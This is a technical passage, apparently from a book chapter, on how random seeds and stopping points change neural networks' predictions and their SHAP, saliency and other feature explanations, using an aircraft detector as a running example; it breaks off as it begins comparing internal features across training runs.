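In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, a separate study from their work on stopping points, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured ambiguity while varying one source of randomness at a time. They used three tabular data sets (spoken letters, small scans of digits, and waveforms) and two image data sets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). For each data set, they trained 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, 100 only in the order of the data, 100 only in dropout, and 100 in all three. They repeated this with four mini-batch sizes and set the margin $\epsilon$ between 0.1 and 3 percentage points.

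Ambiguity, the share of pictures on which at least two networks in the set disagreed, reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 and was usually below 20% on Fashion-MNIST. The CIFAR-10 networks were right on about 86% of the pictures, so two typical networks could disagree on at most about 28%. Ambiguity was higher because it counts disagreements across the whole set.

A larger Rashomon set did not mean more disagreement. On the tabular data, networks with different starting weights varied more in accuracy than networks that differed in data order or dropout, so fewer of them were within a given margin of the best. But those few disagreed on more inputs. When everything varied at once, the results were close to those for starting weights alone. On the image datasets, the source of randomness made much less difference.

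The picture results fit Summers and Dinneen's finding that any one source of randomness causes about as much churn as all of them together, but the tabular results don't. The learning rate may explain the difference. Apicella and colleagues trained the tabular networks at a rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the rate for pictures, and Ly and Gong found that small differences matter less at low rates. A change in data order has an effect only if training enlarges it, while different starting weights are far apart from the beginning. The networks with fixed starting weights all used the same draw, from seed 0, and another draw might have given more or less disagreement.

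### Language models from many seeds

Few research groups can afford to train a language model repeatedly, so several groups have released sets of runs for others to study. MultiBERTs (2022) contains 25 versions of BERT trained from different seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Including the original runs, there are ten models of each size, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run has 154 checkpoints, so researchers can compare stopping points as well as seeds.

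Van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions and compared their answers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Models of the same size generally had similar accuracy across seeds, but kappa between seeds was only about 0.5 from step 10,000 until training ended at step 143,000. If each question has four options and the models choose them equally often, $p_e$ is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means two models give different answers to 37.5% of the questions. These small models get many questions wrong, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

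Agreement between seeds was higher early in training, peaking at about 0.7 near step 1,000. This may be because language models at that stage rely heavily on how common individual words are, which is much the same whatever the seed.

A model stopped at step 10,000 differed from its finished version about as much as two finished models from different seeds differed from each other. Up to that step, a model's answers agreed with its final answers at a kappa of only about 0.5. Agreement then rose until the end of the run.

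Only two of the 50 runs had clearly unusual accuracy. Both used the largest model size, and their loss jumped suddenly during training. Van der Wal and colleagues could identify them as outliers only because they had other runs for comparison.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) provides indirect evidence that models with nearly equal loss can disagree. Across five training runs of a model with 300 million weights, each with a different seed, the loss had a standard deviation of about 0.008. Combining the outputs of several such models still lowered the loss, so their outputs must have differed.

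Fine-tuned models can disagree much less. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The table shows averages over the ten pairs of seeds for three of these tasks, each with two possible answers. Accuracy varied little between seeds on the first two tasks and somewhat more on the third.

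| Task | Error rate | Both models wrong | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence answer the question? | 5.5% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 15.0% | 12.3% | 5.2% |
| Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | 31.6% | 21.1% | 20.9% |

If the models had made their errors independently, churn on the yes-or-no questions would have been about 25%. It was 5.2% because the models made most of their errors on the same questions. This may be partly because they share pre-trained weights and partly because some questions are hard for any model. High agreement therefore does not show that models are accurate, since two models that agree on 95% of the questions can both be wrong on 12% of them.

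### Equal on the test set, different elsewhere

These comparisons use test data that resemble the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined what happens when the data change. They called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Nothing in such a procedure favours a model that will also work on data from other sources.

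They distinguished this from cases where relying on a misleading cue reduces a network's errors on the training data. If doctors have drawn ink marks around suspicious moles, a network can make fewer errors by looking for ink, and every run is likely to learn to do so. In an underspecified task, a network can do equally well with or without the misleading cue, so the seed may determine whether the network relies on it. The detector's task would be underspecified if wings and clouds were equally good signs of a glider in its training pictures.

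D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's rank on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its rank on the pixelated ones.

Churn was 50.9% on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, compared with 24.5% on ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the seed, because the networks got about 74% of the ObjectNet pictures wrong and so had more room to disagree. The spread in accuracy is better evidence. It was larger on ObjectNet than random errors would explain ($p = 0.002$), so some networks were better than others at these photographs,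 but it was consistent with random errors on the ordinary test pictures ($p = 0.203$).

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease caused by diabetes, using images from four types of camera. The networks' performance varied more on a fifth type, absent from the training data, than on the other four. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar types, but their reliability clearly differed for the fifth.

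D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 20 times from each of five pre-training runs, which gave 100 models for judging how similar two sentences are. The models' scores correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated a sentence about a profession, such as doctor, as closer to one about a man or one about a woman. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender much more than others.

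Recent models have the same problem. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on a language model adapted to transcribe speech and trained with six seeds. The share of words it got wrong varied between seeds by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the collection used for training, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. For a model with a language component four times as large, the ranges over three seeds were 0.06 and 2.66 points.

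Large differences can also arise without a change of data source. *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about videos of musical performances. Training with three different seeds gave accuracies of 91.6%, 97.3% and 99.1%, although the final losses were nearly identical. Most of the gap came from comparison questions, on which one model scored about 76% and another 100%. An engineer who looked only at the validation loss would have missed this difference, though three runs are too few to show how often it happens.

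### The case that the variation is harmless

Jordan (2023), in *Calibrated Chaos*, drew the opposite conclusion from a very large experiment. The paper's subtitle calls variance between runs "harmless and inevitable". A revised version, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, drops that phrase but keeps the main argument that, in standard training, different seeds produce almost equally good networks, and most of the variation in their test scores comes from the limited size of the test set.

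Jordan trained a nine-layer image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, for 64 epochs each time. Accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the test set in half to check whether the networks that scored best on some pictures also did better on others. The top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

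He then examined individual pictures. One test picture was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If success on one has nothing to do with success on the other, 21.97% of networks should get both right, and 21.83% did. Suppose errors are independent in this way across all $n$ test pictures, and a share $\varepsilon_i$ of networks gets picture $i$ wrong. The variance of the test score is then

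$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Only the excess can come from real differences in quality. Because variances add, the excess is about $\sqrt{0.149^2 - 0.145^2}$, which Jordan estimates from the unrounded figures as 0.033 points. This is the standard deviation in accuracy between runs if every network were tested on unlimited pictures of the same kind. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimate was 0.034 points.

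The "inevitable" part of the argument depends on calibration. Suppose a share $q$ of all training runs would produce a detector that reports an aircraft in a given tile. The runs are calibrated as a group if a share $q$ of all tiles with that value of $q$ contain an aircraft. On such a tile, a randomly chosen network reports an aircraft with probability $q$ and is then wrong with probability $1-q$. It reports none with probability $1-q$ and is then wrong with probability $q$. Its chance of error is therefore $2q(1-q)$.

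For a single tile, the variance between runs is $q(1-q)$, which is half the error rate. If the networks are equally good overall, the variance of the score on $n$ tiles is about

$$\frac{\text{average error rate}}{2n}.$$

Jordan tested this formula on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10, and it explained 99.6% of the differences in variance between them. For the detector, with a 5% error rate and 1,000 test tiles, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Two versions could easily score 94.6% and 95.4% without either being better.

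This is a strong argument against searching for lucky seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the best of 80 runs should score about 0.36 points above the average, but nearly all of that gain would disappear on new pictures. It also casts doubt on efforts to reduce the spread for its own sake. Ahmed, Samuel and colleagues (*Learning to be Reproducible*, 2026) designed a loss function that reduced the standard deviation of one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.14 to 0.08 points. By Jordan's reasoning, a spread of 0.14 points may be mostly noise from the test set. The new loss may make networks agree on more pictures, which would be useful, but the smaller spread doesn't prove that it does.

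Jordan reports limits to his own result. When he trained for only four epochs, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, and he attributed 0.52 of that to real differences between the networks. The length of training can therefore determine whether the seed affects quality. He also fine-tuned BERT-Large 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated real spread was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base, so trying several seeds is worthwhile for BERT-Large.

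The other exception occurs when the test data differ from the training data. When Jordan tested his ImageNet networks on sketches of the same kinds of object, the estimated real spread rose from 0.034 to 0.257 points. On ObjectNet it was about 0.18 points. These figures support D'Amour and colleagues' main claim, although the differences are smaller than those they found on pixelated pictures.

### What equal average accuracy leaves open

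The calibration argument also implies that churn is substantial. The probability that two randomly chosen networks disagree on a tile, with one reporting an aircraft and the other not, is $2q(1-q)$. This is the same expression as for the error rate, so calibrated networks that are wrong on 5% of tiles also disagree on 5% of them. Jordan includes a proof that this holds for any number of classes, a result Yiding Jiang and colleagues first published in 2021. Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks disagreed on 5.19% of the test pictures after 128 epochs of training, so changing the seed can change the answer for about one picture in 20 even when overall accuracy stays the same.

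The rule is only approximate. It fits Summers and Dinneen's networks, which had an error rate of about 10% and a churn of 10.7%. But D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks were wrong on 24% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and disagreed on 16%, and the RoBERTa models for yes-or-no questions disagreed on only about a third as many questions as they got wrong. In these cases, the networks share more of their errors than calibration would allow. Retraining changes fewer decisions, but comparing two networks also reveals fewer of their mistakes.

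Averages can also hide differences in rare conditions. Suppose half of all training runs produce a detector that misses 5% of gliders seen against cloud, and the other half produce one that misses 30%. If one tile in 1,000 shows such a glider, the two kinds of detector differ in overall accuracy by only 0.025 percentage points. A difference that small would be consistent with Jordan's estimate for CIFAR-10, and almost no practical test would rule it out.

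Jordan's data on pairs of pictures partly answer this objection. If some networks were especially bad at one kind of picture, a network that missed one such picture would be more likely to miss another. Among almost 50 million pairs, he found only five where the share of networks that got both right differed by more than two percentage points from the share expected if errors were independent. However, this test would not detect the pattern in the glider example. The chance of missing both of two such gliders is $(0.05^2 + 0.30^2)/2 = 4.6\%$, compared with $0.175^2 = 3.1\%$ if the errors were independent. The difference of 1.6 points is below his threshold.

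There is less direct evidence that seeds matter for particular groups within familiar data. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten networks for diagnosing skin conditions across four skin types. Only one type showed more variation in accuracy between networks than sampling noise would easily explain ($p = 0.03$), and they describe the result as exploratory. The gap on comparison questions in the musical model is much larger, but it comes from three runs.

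Jordan's view is right when only the total number of errors matters and new data resemble the old. If an airport uses the detector to estimate how many aircraft appear in a year of archived pictures, the choice of seed makes little difference. The same is true when researchers measure the average accuracy of a training method, but they need to allow for noise when they compare single models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to a statistical test for medical imaging models, and finds that more evidence is then needed to claim that one model is better.

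D'Amour and colleagues' view is the better guide for a detector in a cockpit. The pilot depends on the detector's result for one aircraft at a time, sometimes in light or weather that the training pictures barely cover, and a retrained version may give a different result.

Engineers can use Jordan's method to find where the seed affects quality. They could train ten detectors and test each on 1,000 tiles from flights into a low sun. If the detectors are wrong on about 20% of these tiles, their error rates would have a standard deviation of about 1 point, assuming the networks are calibrated and their errors are independent. A standard deviation of 3 points would suggest that some detectors really are better in that light, and the engineers could then use a second set of such tiles to choose among them.

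## Whether explanations of single decisions survive retraining

Even when two versions of the detector agree on 19 tiles in 20, they may base those shared answers on different parts of the picture. If so, an engineer who has checked that the installed version relies on wings would have to check again after retraining. Researchers study this by training a network several times and comparing the explanations of the same decision.

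### Saliency maps and SHAP values

A saliency map uses a gradient, but not the one used in training. The map keeps the weights fixed and gives the rate at which the network's score $f(x)$ changes with each input feature, such as the brightness of one pixel:

$$s_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

A large value means a tiny change in feature $i$ would change the score a lot. The map describes only tiny changes to this one picture. Integrated Gradients, a related method, adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral input, such as a black picture, to the real one.

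SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, compares the network's output with and without a feature. It adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. A network needs a value for every feature, so SHAP fills in the absent ones from other examples, called the background. If $S$ is the set of features that keep their real values and $Z$ is a random background example, the expected output is

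$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_Z\big[f(x_S, Z_{\text{rest}})\big].$$

With $d$ features in total, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The term in square brackets is what feature $i$ adds to the output when the features in $S$ are already present. The fraction averages this over every order of adding the features one by one.

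The sum for each feature has $2^{d-1}$ terms, or 32,768 when there are 16 features, and every term requires the network's output on many background examples. Programs therefore usually use a sample of background examples, and often a sample of the feature sets too. As a result, SHAP can give two different explanations of the same decision by the same network.

### Counting shared features

People mostly read the top of a list of features, so researchers often compare only the highest-scoring ones. If $I_k(A)$ is the set of the $k$ features with the highest scores in network A's explanation, the top-$k$ overlap is

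$$\frac{|I_k(A) \cap I_k(B)|}{k}.$$

Suppose a simplified detector receives 40 features instead of a picture, and networks A and B both detect a glider. A's five highest-scoring features are wing length, cloud edge, brightness, tail shape and contrast. B's are wing length, wing width, tail shape, fuselage length and the absence of a propeller. They share wing length and tail shape, so the overlap is 2/5, or 40%. Two random choices of five features from the 40 would overlap by 5/40, or 12.5%, on average.

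The measure exaggerates small changes when features have nearly equal scores. If A's fifth and sixth features score 0.101 and 0.100, a tiny change swaps them and can lower the overlap by 20 percentage points.

### Identical answers with unrelated gradients

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that a network's answers place almost no limits on its gradients. For any binary classifier and any unrelated function $g$ that is continuous, bounded and piecewise differentiable, there is another classifier that gives the same answer to every input but has the gradients of $g$ everywhere except in an arbitrarily narrow strip around the decision boundary.

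The proof constructs the second classifier:

1. Divide the inputs into regions in which the first classifier gives only one answer.
2. In each region with a positive answer, add a constant to $g$ that makes it positive throughout. In each region with a negative answer, subtract a constant that makes it negative throughout.
3. Close to a boundary, shrink the result towards zero so that the score changes sign without a jump.

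The sign of the new score matches the original answer everywhere. Adding a constant does not change a gradient, so the gradients outside the strip are still those of $g$.

For example, a detector might take only two measurements, $x_1$ for the wings and $x_2$ for the amount of cloud, each between −1 and 1. A positive score means "glider". Network A's score is $x_1$. Network B's score is $x_2 + 1.1$ when $x_1$ is positive and $x_2 - 1.1$ when it is negative. Both networks report a glider exactly when $x_1$ is positive, so the amount of cloud never changes either network's answer.

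The table gives both kinds of explanation for a tile with $x_1 = x_2 = 0.5$. The SHAP background consists of measurements spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1, and the calculation ignores the narrow strip.

| | Network A: wings, cloud | Network B: wings, cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| SHAP | 0.5, 0 | 1.1, 0.5 |

For network B, the average background score is 0. Fixing the wings at 0.5 raises it to 1.1, and then fixing the cloud raises it to 1.6. In the opposite order, the cloud still adds 0.5 and the wings 1.1. SHAP therefore ranks the wings first for both networks, while the saliency map for B assigns all the importance to the cloud, which cannot change B's answer. The map still gives the correct slope of B's score, because the wings affect that score only through a sudden jump at $x_1 = 0$.

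The theorem shows what can exist, not what training produces, so Black and colleagues also measured real networks.

### Explanations from networks with different seeds

Black and colleagues trained 500 networks with different starting weights on each of several tabular data sets, and another 500 that differed only in which one training example was left out. They drew 24 networks from each group and compared the saliency maps of every pair on the same test cases. For reference, they compared the maps a single network gives for different cases. The table shows the average top-5 overlap on four data sets. The last column gives the expected overlap between two random sets of five features.

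| Data | Features | Different starting weights | One training example removed | Different cases, one network | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 61 | 27% | 49% | 20% | 8% |
| Brain recordings | 178 | 12% | 25% | 14% | 3% |
| US incomes | 96 | 83% | 89% | 46% | 5% |
| Taiwanese loans | 32 | 76% | 91% | 55% | 16% |

On the brain recordings, two networks' explanations of the same recording overlapped slightly less than one network's explanations of two different recordings. Inaccuracy cannot be the reason, because the networks were about 98% accurate at recognising seizures. However, each feature is the reading at one moment, so two networks that respond to the same wave at neighbouring moments would share no top features. The 12% overlap may therefore understate how similar the networks are.

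The German loan networks were right only about three quarters of the time and often disagreed with each other. Some of the low overlap between their explanations may therefore come from cases where they gave different answers.

Apicella and colleagues studied starting weights, data order and dropout, and avoided this problem by comparing explanations only where both networks gave the same answer. They used saliency maps, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. Occlusion covers part of the input and records the change in output, while layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the layers. On tabular data, explanations generally overlapped less when the starting weights varied than when only the data order or dropout varied. Results were similar for all four methods.

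The source of randomness mattered less on photographs. Apicella and colleagues suggest that image networks learn similar basic visual features whatever the seed, which is the more plausible of their two explanations, though they did not test it. They also suggest that chance agreement may contribute, because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 picture contains about 307 values and the top 10% of a table only a handful. But two random choices of 10% of the features overlap by 10% on average, however many features there are.

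Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, used a different measure. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks an explanation came from. If its accuracy is $M$, the consistency of the two networks is

$$1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|,$$

so consistency is 100% if the classifier can only guess and 0% if it is always right. For networks that read handwritten digits and differed only in their seeds, the classifier was right about 97.5% of the time, which is a consistency of 5%. Across all their experiments with neural networks, which included chest X-rays, the average was about 33%. For support vector machines, an older method with a convex loss, it was 94%.

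These percentages show that retraining changes the explanations recognisably, but not by how much, and they are not shares of features. If network A's maps were always very slightly brighter in one corner than B's, the classifier could tell them apart every time, although a person would see no difference.

Leventi-Peetz and Östreich used Grad-CAM to explain classifications by the cat-and-dog network, which they had made repeatable on each machine. Grad-CAM draws a heat map of the picture regions that contributed most to a classification. The map for a photograph of a chow, a breed of dog, was the same each time they retrained the network on the same machine. Both the map and the classification differed between machines. The network trained on an NVIDIA graphics processor classified the photograph as "chow" with a probability of 88%, and the one trained on an AMD processor classified it as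 "cat" with 76%.

The two maps explain different answers, so they can't show whether the reasons would have changed if the answer had stayed the same. But they show that fixing every seed preserves an explanation only if the arithmetic gives the same results on each run. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich also describe the number of training epochs as arbitrary, and stopping at a different epoch might have changed both the answer and the map.

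### Separating the network from the explanation method

Two SHAP explanations can differ because the networks differ or because SHAP drew different samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested these causes separately in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. To measure disagreement caused by the model, they changed the training seed and kept the explanation seed fixed. To measure disagreement caused by the explainer, they kept one trained model and changed the seed that selects 100 background examples. They used five seeds for each measurement and compared all ten pairs of explanations for every test case.

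The tests covered neural networks and tree-based models on four data sets. On the two small ones, with 392 medical records and 988 loan applications, changing the model generally caused more disagreement between explanations than changing the explainer's sample, though not for every type of model. On the two large ones, with about 45,000 records each, changing the sample caused more. A likely reason is that small data sets leave more room for trained models to differ, but four data sets are too few to establish that size is the cause.

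The explainer's effect can be large. Using a large data set on people who fall behind on debts, Hwang and colleagues kept a neural network fixed and changed only the background sample. With 100 background examples, the three most important features changed in 49% of comparisons and the most important feature changed in 43%. With 1,600 examples, the top three still changed in 19%.

SHAP's explanation of a decision could change between runs even when the network was confident. A network gave one loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Of five SHAP runs on this decision, no two gave the same top three features. Two of the runs had no top features in common. One listed the loan amount, existing loans and the length of the loan, while the other listed savings, the current account and credit history.

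Feature rankings can change a lot even when the scores behind them change little. When Hwang and colleagues measured the distance between lists of scores instead of comparing rankings, almost no pair of lists differed by more than their reference for random variation. Many features had similar scores, so small changes reordered them. Someone who reads only the top three features would still get a different account of the decision.

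The experiment cannot fully separate randomness in the model from randomness in SHAP. SHAP may also sample which combinations of features to test, and the explainer seed did not control that choice. This matters most for the loan applications, which have 16 features. The other three data sets have at most ten, few enough for the main SHAP program to test every combination. Even when SHAP used the whole training set as the background, leaving no background sample to vary, the neural networks' top three features for loan applications changed in about 9–13% of comparisons. The same noise was present when Hwang and colleagues changed the model seed, so some of the disagreement they attributed to the model may come from SHAP.

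The model seed also controls all other randomness in training and model selection, so the results don't show how much of the variation attributed to the model comes from the starting weights. Detector engineers who want to compare SHAP explanations before and after retraining should first run SHAP on the old version several times. If those explanations differ from each other as much as they differ from the new version's, engineers can learn little about the network from the comparison.

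### Explanations from checkpoints of one run

Explanations can also change with the stopping point. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, fine-tuned two small language models for five epochs and computed the importance of each word in 500 fixed texts after every epoch. If $E_t(x)$ lists the importance of the words in text $x$ after epoch $t$, the drift is

$$D_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\Big[1 - \rho\big(E_t(x),\, E_{t-1}(x)\big)\Big],$$

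where $n$ is the number of texts and $\rho$ is the rank correlation, which is 1 when both lists put the words in the same order. Drift fell early in training and then stayed low, while accuracy changed only slightly.

Dhayalkar also defines the point at which explanations become stable as the first epoch from which the average drift over two epochs is no higher than the median drift of the run. This was epoch 3 in every run, but the definition guarantees that result if drift falls steadily over five epochs. The four drift values are then $D_2 > D_3 > D_4 > D_5$, and their median is $(D_3 + D_4)/2$. The average of $D_2$ and $D_3$ is above the median and the average of $D_3$ and $D_4$ equals it, so the definition is first met at epoch 3. The fall in drift is evidence that the explanations settled, and the agreement on epoch 3 adds nothing to it.

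In a second experiment, Dhayalkar inserted a marker word that gave away the right answer into 80% of the training texts. The marker's share of the total importance peaked near epoch 3. The models' best accuracy on texts without markers was 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points lower than after ordinary training. An engineer with only the contaminated data would have had no ordinary run for comparison, and so could have noticed the problem from the explanations but not from the accuracy.

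Other work also finds large changes early in a run. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) describes a small network that sorts mathematical curves into two classes. Its saliency map, averaged over many curves, looked like noise after one epoch and had a smooth structure by the fourth. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) follows a language model with 7 billion weights through fine-tuning. The importance of different parts of the prompt changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and noticeably again between steps 8,000 and 10,000. The test cases were all ones the model got wrong at step 1,000, so some of the change may reflect that it later got them right.

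Dhayalkar repeated the experiments with three seeds but compared each model only with its own earlier checkpoints. The explanations could therefore stabilize within each run and still differ between runs.

### Why correlated features make rankings unstable

If two features carry the same information, the starting weights can determine which one a model relies on. Suppose a linear model outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the two inputs are equal in every training example. The data fix only the sum $w_1 + w_2$, which should be 1, so the difference between the weights keeps its starting value throughout training.

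A run that starts at $w_1 = 0.3$ and $w_2 = -0.1$ ends at 0.7 and 0.3, so the first feature is more important. Swapping the starting values also swaps the final weights, which makes the second feature more important. Both models make identical predictions whenever the two features have equal values, and each ranking is correct for its own model.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a general result about rankings of the features that matter most to a model. A ranking is faithful if it matches the model, stable if retraining doesn't change it, and complete if it orders every pair of features. If retraining can produce two models that rely on a pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking can have all three properties. A ranking that follows each model changes between them, a ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one model,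 and a ranking that calls the pair a tie is incomplete. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. SHAP can rank income first after about half of the retraining runs and the debt ratio first after the other half. The lender's stated reason for refusing a loan would then depend on the random seed, even though SHAP describes each model correctly. Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68%. They mostly tested boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, so the figure may be different for neural networks.

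Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated in almost any photograph, so rankings of single pixels are likely to be unstable even when two networks rely on the same wing. Explanations of larger regions may be more stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides pictures into a grid, scores each region's contribution and measures how the region scores of different models correlate. The correlations were stable across seeds for two types of image network, even though attribution maps can vary between seeds. Detector engineers could therefore compare how much of the total importance falls on the aircraft and on the sky instead of ranking individual pixels.

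### What an unstable explanation can support

Researchers disagree about whether a change after retraining counts against an explanation. Watson and colleagues treat consistency as a sign of a robust model, because users don't expect a small update to change the reasons for a decision. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) makes stability part of the definition of a reliable explanation. Its index is $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average difference between explanations before and after a small change, which can be a new seed or the next checkpoint.

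A method that highlighted the centre of every picture would get a perfect score of 1 on this index without describing any network. Sengupta and colleagues accept that their index doesn't measure faithfulness and intend it to be used alongside tests that do. Hwang and colleagues found a less extreme case of the same problem. Replacing the random background examples with a few cluster averages made repeated SHAP runs agree much better, but it did so by changing what SHAP calculated. On the debt data, the top three features differed from those found with the full background in 78–90% of comparisons.

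Whether an explanation's instability matters depends on the claim it is meant to support. Suppose an explanation of network A's decision highlights the cloud behind a glider. "Network A's confidence in this tile depends on the cloud" is a claim about one set of weights, so engineers cannot refute it by examining network B.

A single training run is weak evidence that the next version of the network will also depend on the cloud. If the engineers train ten networks and seven depend on the cloud, their best estimate is a chance of about 70% that the next one will too. With only ten runs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 35% and 93%.

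Network A's explanation alone can't support a claim about the task, such as "clouds help to identify gliders." If network B is just as accurate without using the cloud, the cloud isn't necessary for that accuracy. The disagreement is still a useful sign that the task is underspecified, so the engineers could collect pictures of gliders against clear sky.

An explanation shared by many networks would be better evidence about the data than an explanation from one network. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proposes a score for how consistently an explanation recurs across different models that make the same predictions. A high score wouldn't rule out that all the models rely on the same misleading cue.

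### Whether different explanations prove different mechanisms

Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap does not prove that two networks work by different causal mechanisms. For example, the saliency maps of the two-measurement detectors do not overlap, yet in both networks only the wings can change the answer. The cloud does affect network B's score, so whether the networks work differently depends on whether the question is about the answer or the confidence.

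The choice of explanation method can also create or hide a difference. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compares six methods and finds that they often disagree about the same model. It also surveyed 24 data scientists and found no established practice for settling these disagreements. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) follows image networks through fine-tuning and finds that how stable a design's explanations appear depends on the method used to produce them.

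Matching explanations don't prove a shared mechanism either. Dhayalkar cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that some saliency maps hardly depend on the network's weights. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) tested methods on networks that could become more accurate only by relying more on features the researchers had planted in the data, such as a watermark. As accuracy rose during training, SHAP's score for the watermark rose fairly consistently. For most other combinations of method and planted feature, the trend was weak or noisy. An engineer who used one of those methods to compare two checkpoints could easily have missed a change in what the network relied on.

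Better evidence comes from changing the input and observing the output. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich did this with the ready-made network Inception V3 and a photograph of a spaniel and a kitten. The heat map for "Persian cat" highlighted the paws. When they cut the paws out, the probability of "Persian cat" rose from 0.5% to 3%, and the label moved from sixteenth to second place. This is only one picture, and cutting it also changed the rest of the composition, but the result casts doubt on the idea that the paws were evidence for a cat.

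For the detector, engineers could take several hundred tiles of gliders near clouds and replace the clouds with clear sky. If network A's average confidence fell from 0.8 to 0.3 and network B's only from 0.8 to 0.75, network A would depend more on clouds, whatever the two networks' saliency maps looked like. The engineers would also have to edit patches of empty sky in other tiles to check that the editing itself doesn't lower confidence.

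Removing the cloud alone may not change network B's output if the network can also use the wings, so the engineers would need to remove each cue separately and then both together. The results would still describe only how the output depends on the picture. Two networks could respond identically to every edit but compute their answers differently, and researchers have to change the activity of neurons inside the networks to detect that difference.

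## Internal features and circuits that do and do not recur across training runs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its answers. Researchers in the field describe a network by its features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, and its circuits, which are groups of connected parts that carry out a step of the computation. In the detector, for example, some neurons might respond to long thin edges and others to a fuselage, and a later layer might combine the two to identify a glider. If every network trained on the same pictures developed these features and this circuit, engineers could identify them once and rely on that explanation after each retraining. The universality hypothesis is the idea that networks trained on the same task develop the same features and circuits.

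### Comparing the insides of two networks

Engineers can't test this hypothesis by comparing neuron 17 in network A with neuron 17 in network B, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Reordering the neurons to match often isn't enough, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things and one property may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore usually treat a feature as a direction. The activity of a layer with 768 neurons is a list of 768 numbers, or a point in 768-dimensional space, and the point moves in the feature's direction when the property is present.

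Researchers can match two lists of features from the same network by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Researchers commonly count a pair as the same feature if its similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to right angles, so they would rarely meet this threshold by chance.

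Directions in two different networks can't be matched like this, because the axes of the two spaces mean different things. Researchers instead compare how the networks arrange the same inputs. Let $R$ and $R'$ contain the activity of a layer in each network, with one row per picture and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's average. A common measure, linear centred kernel alignment, is

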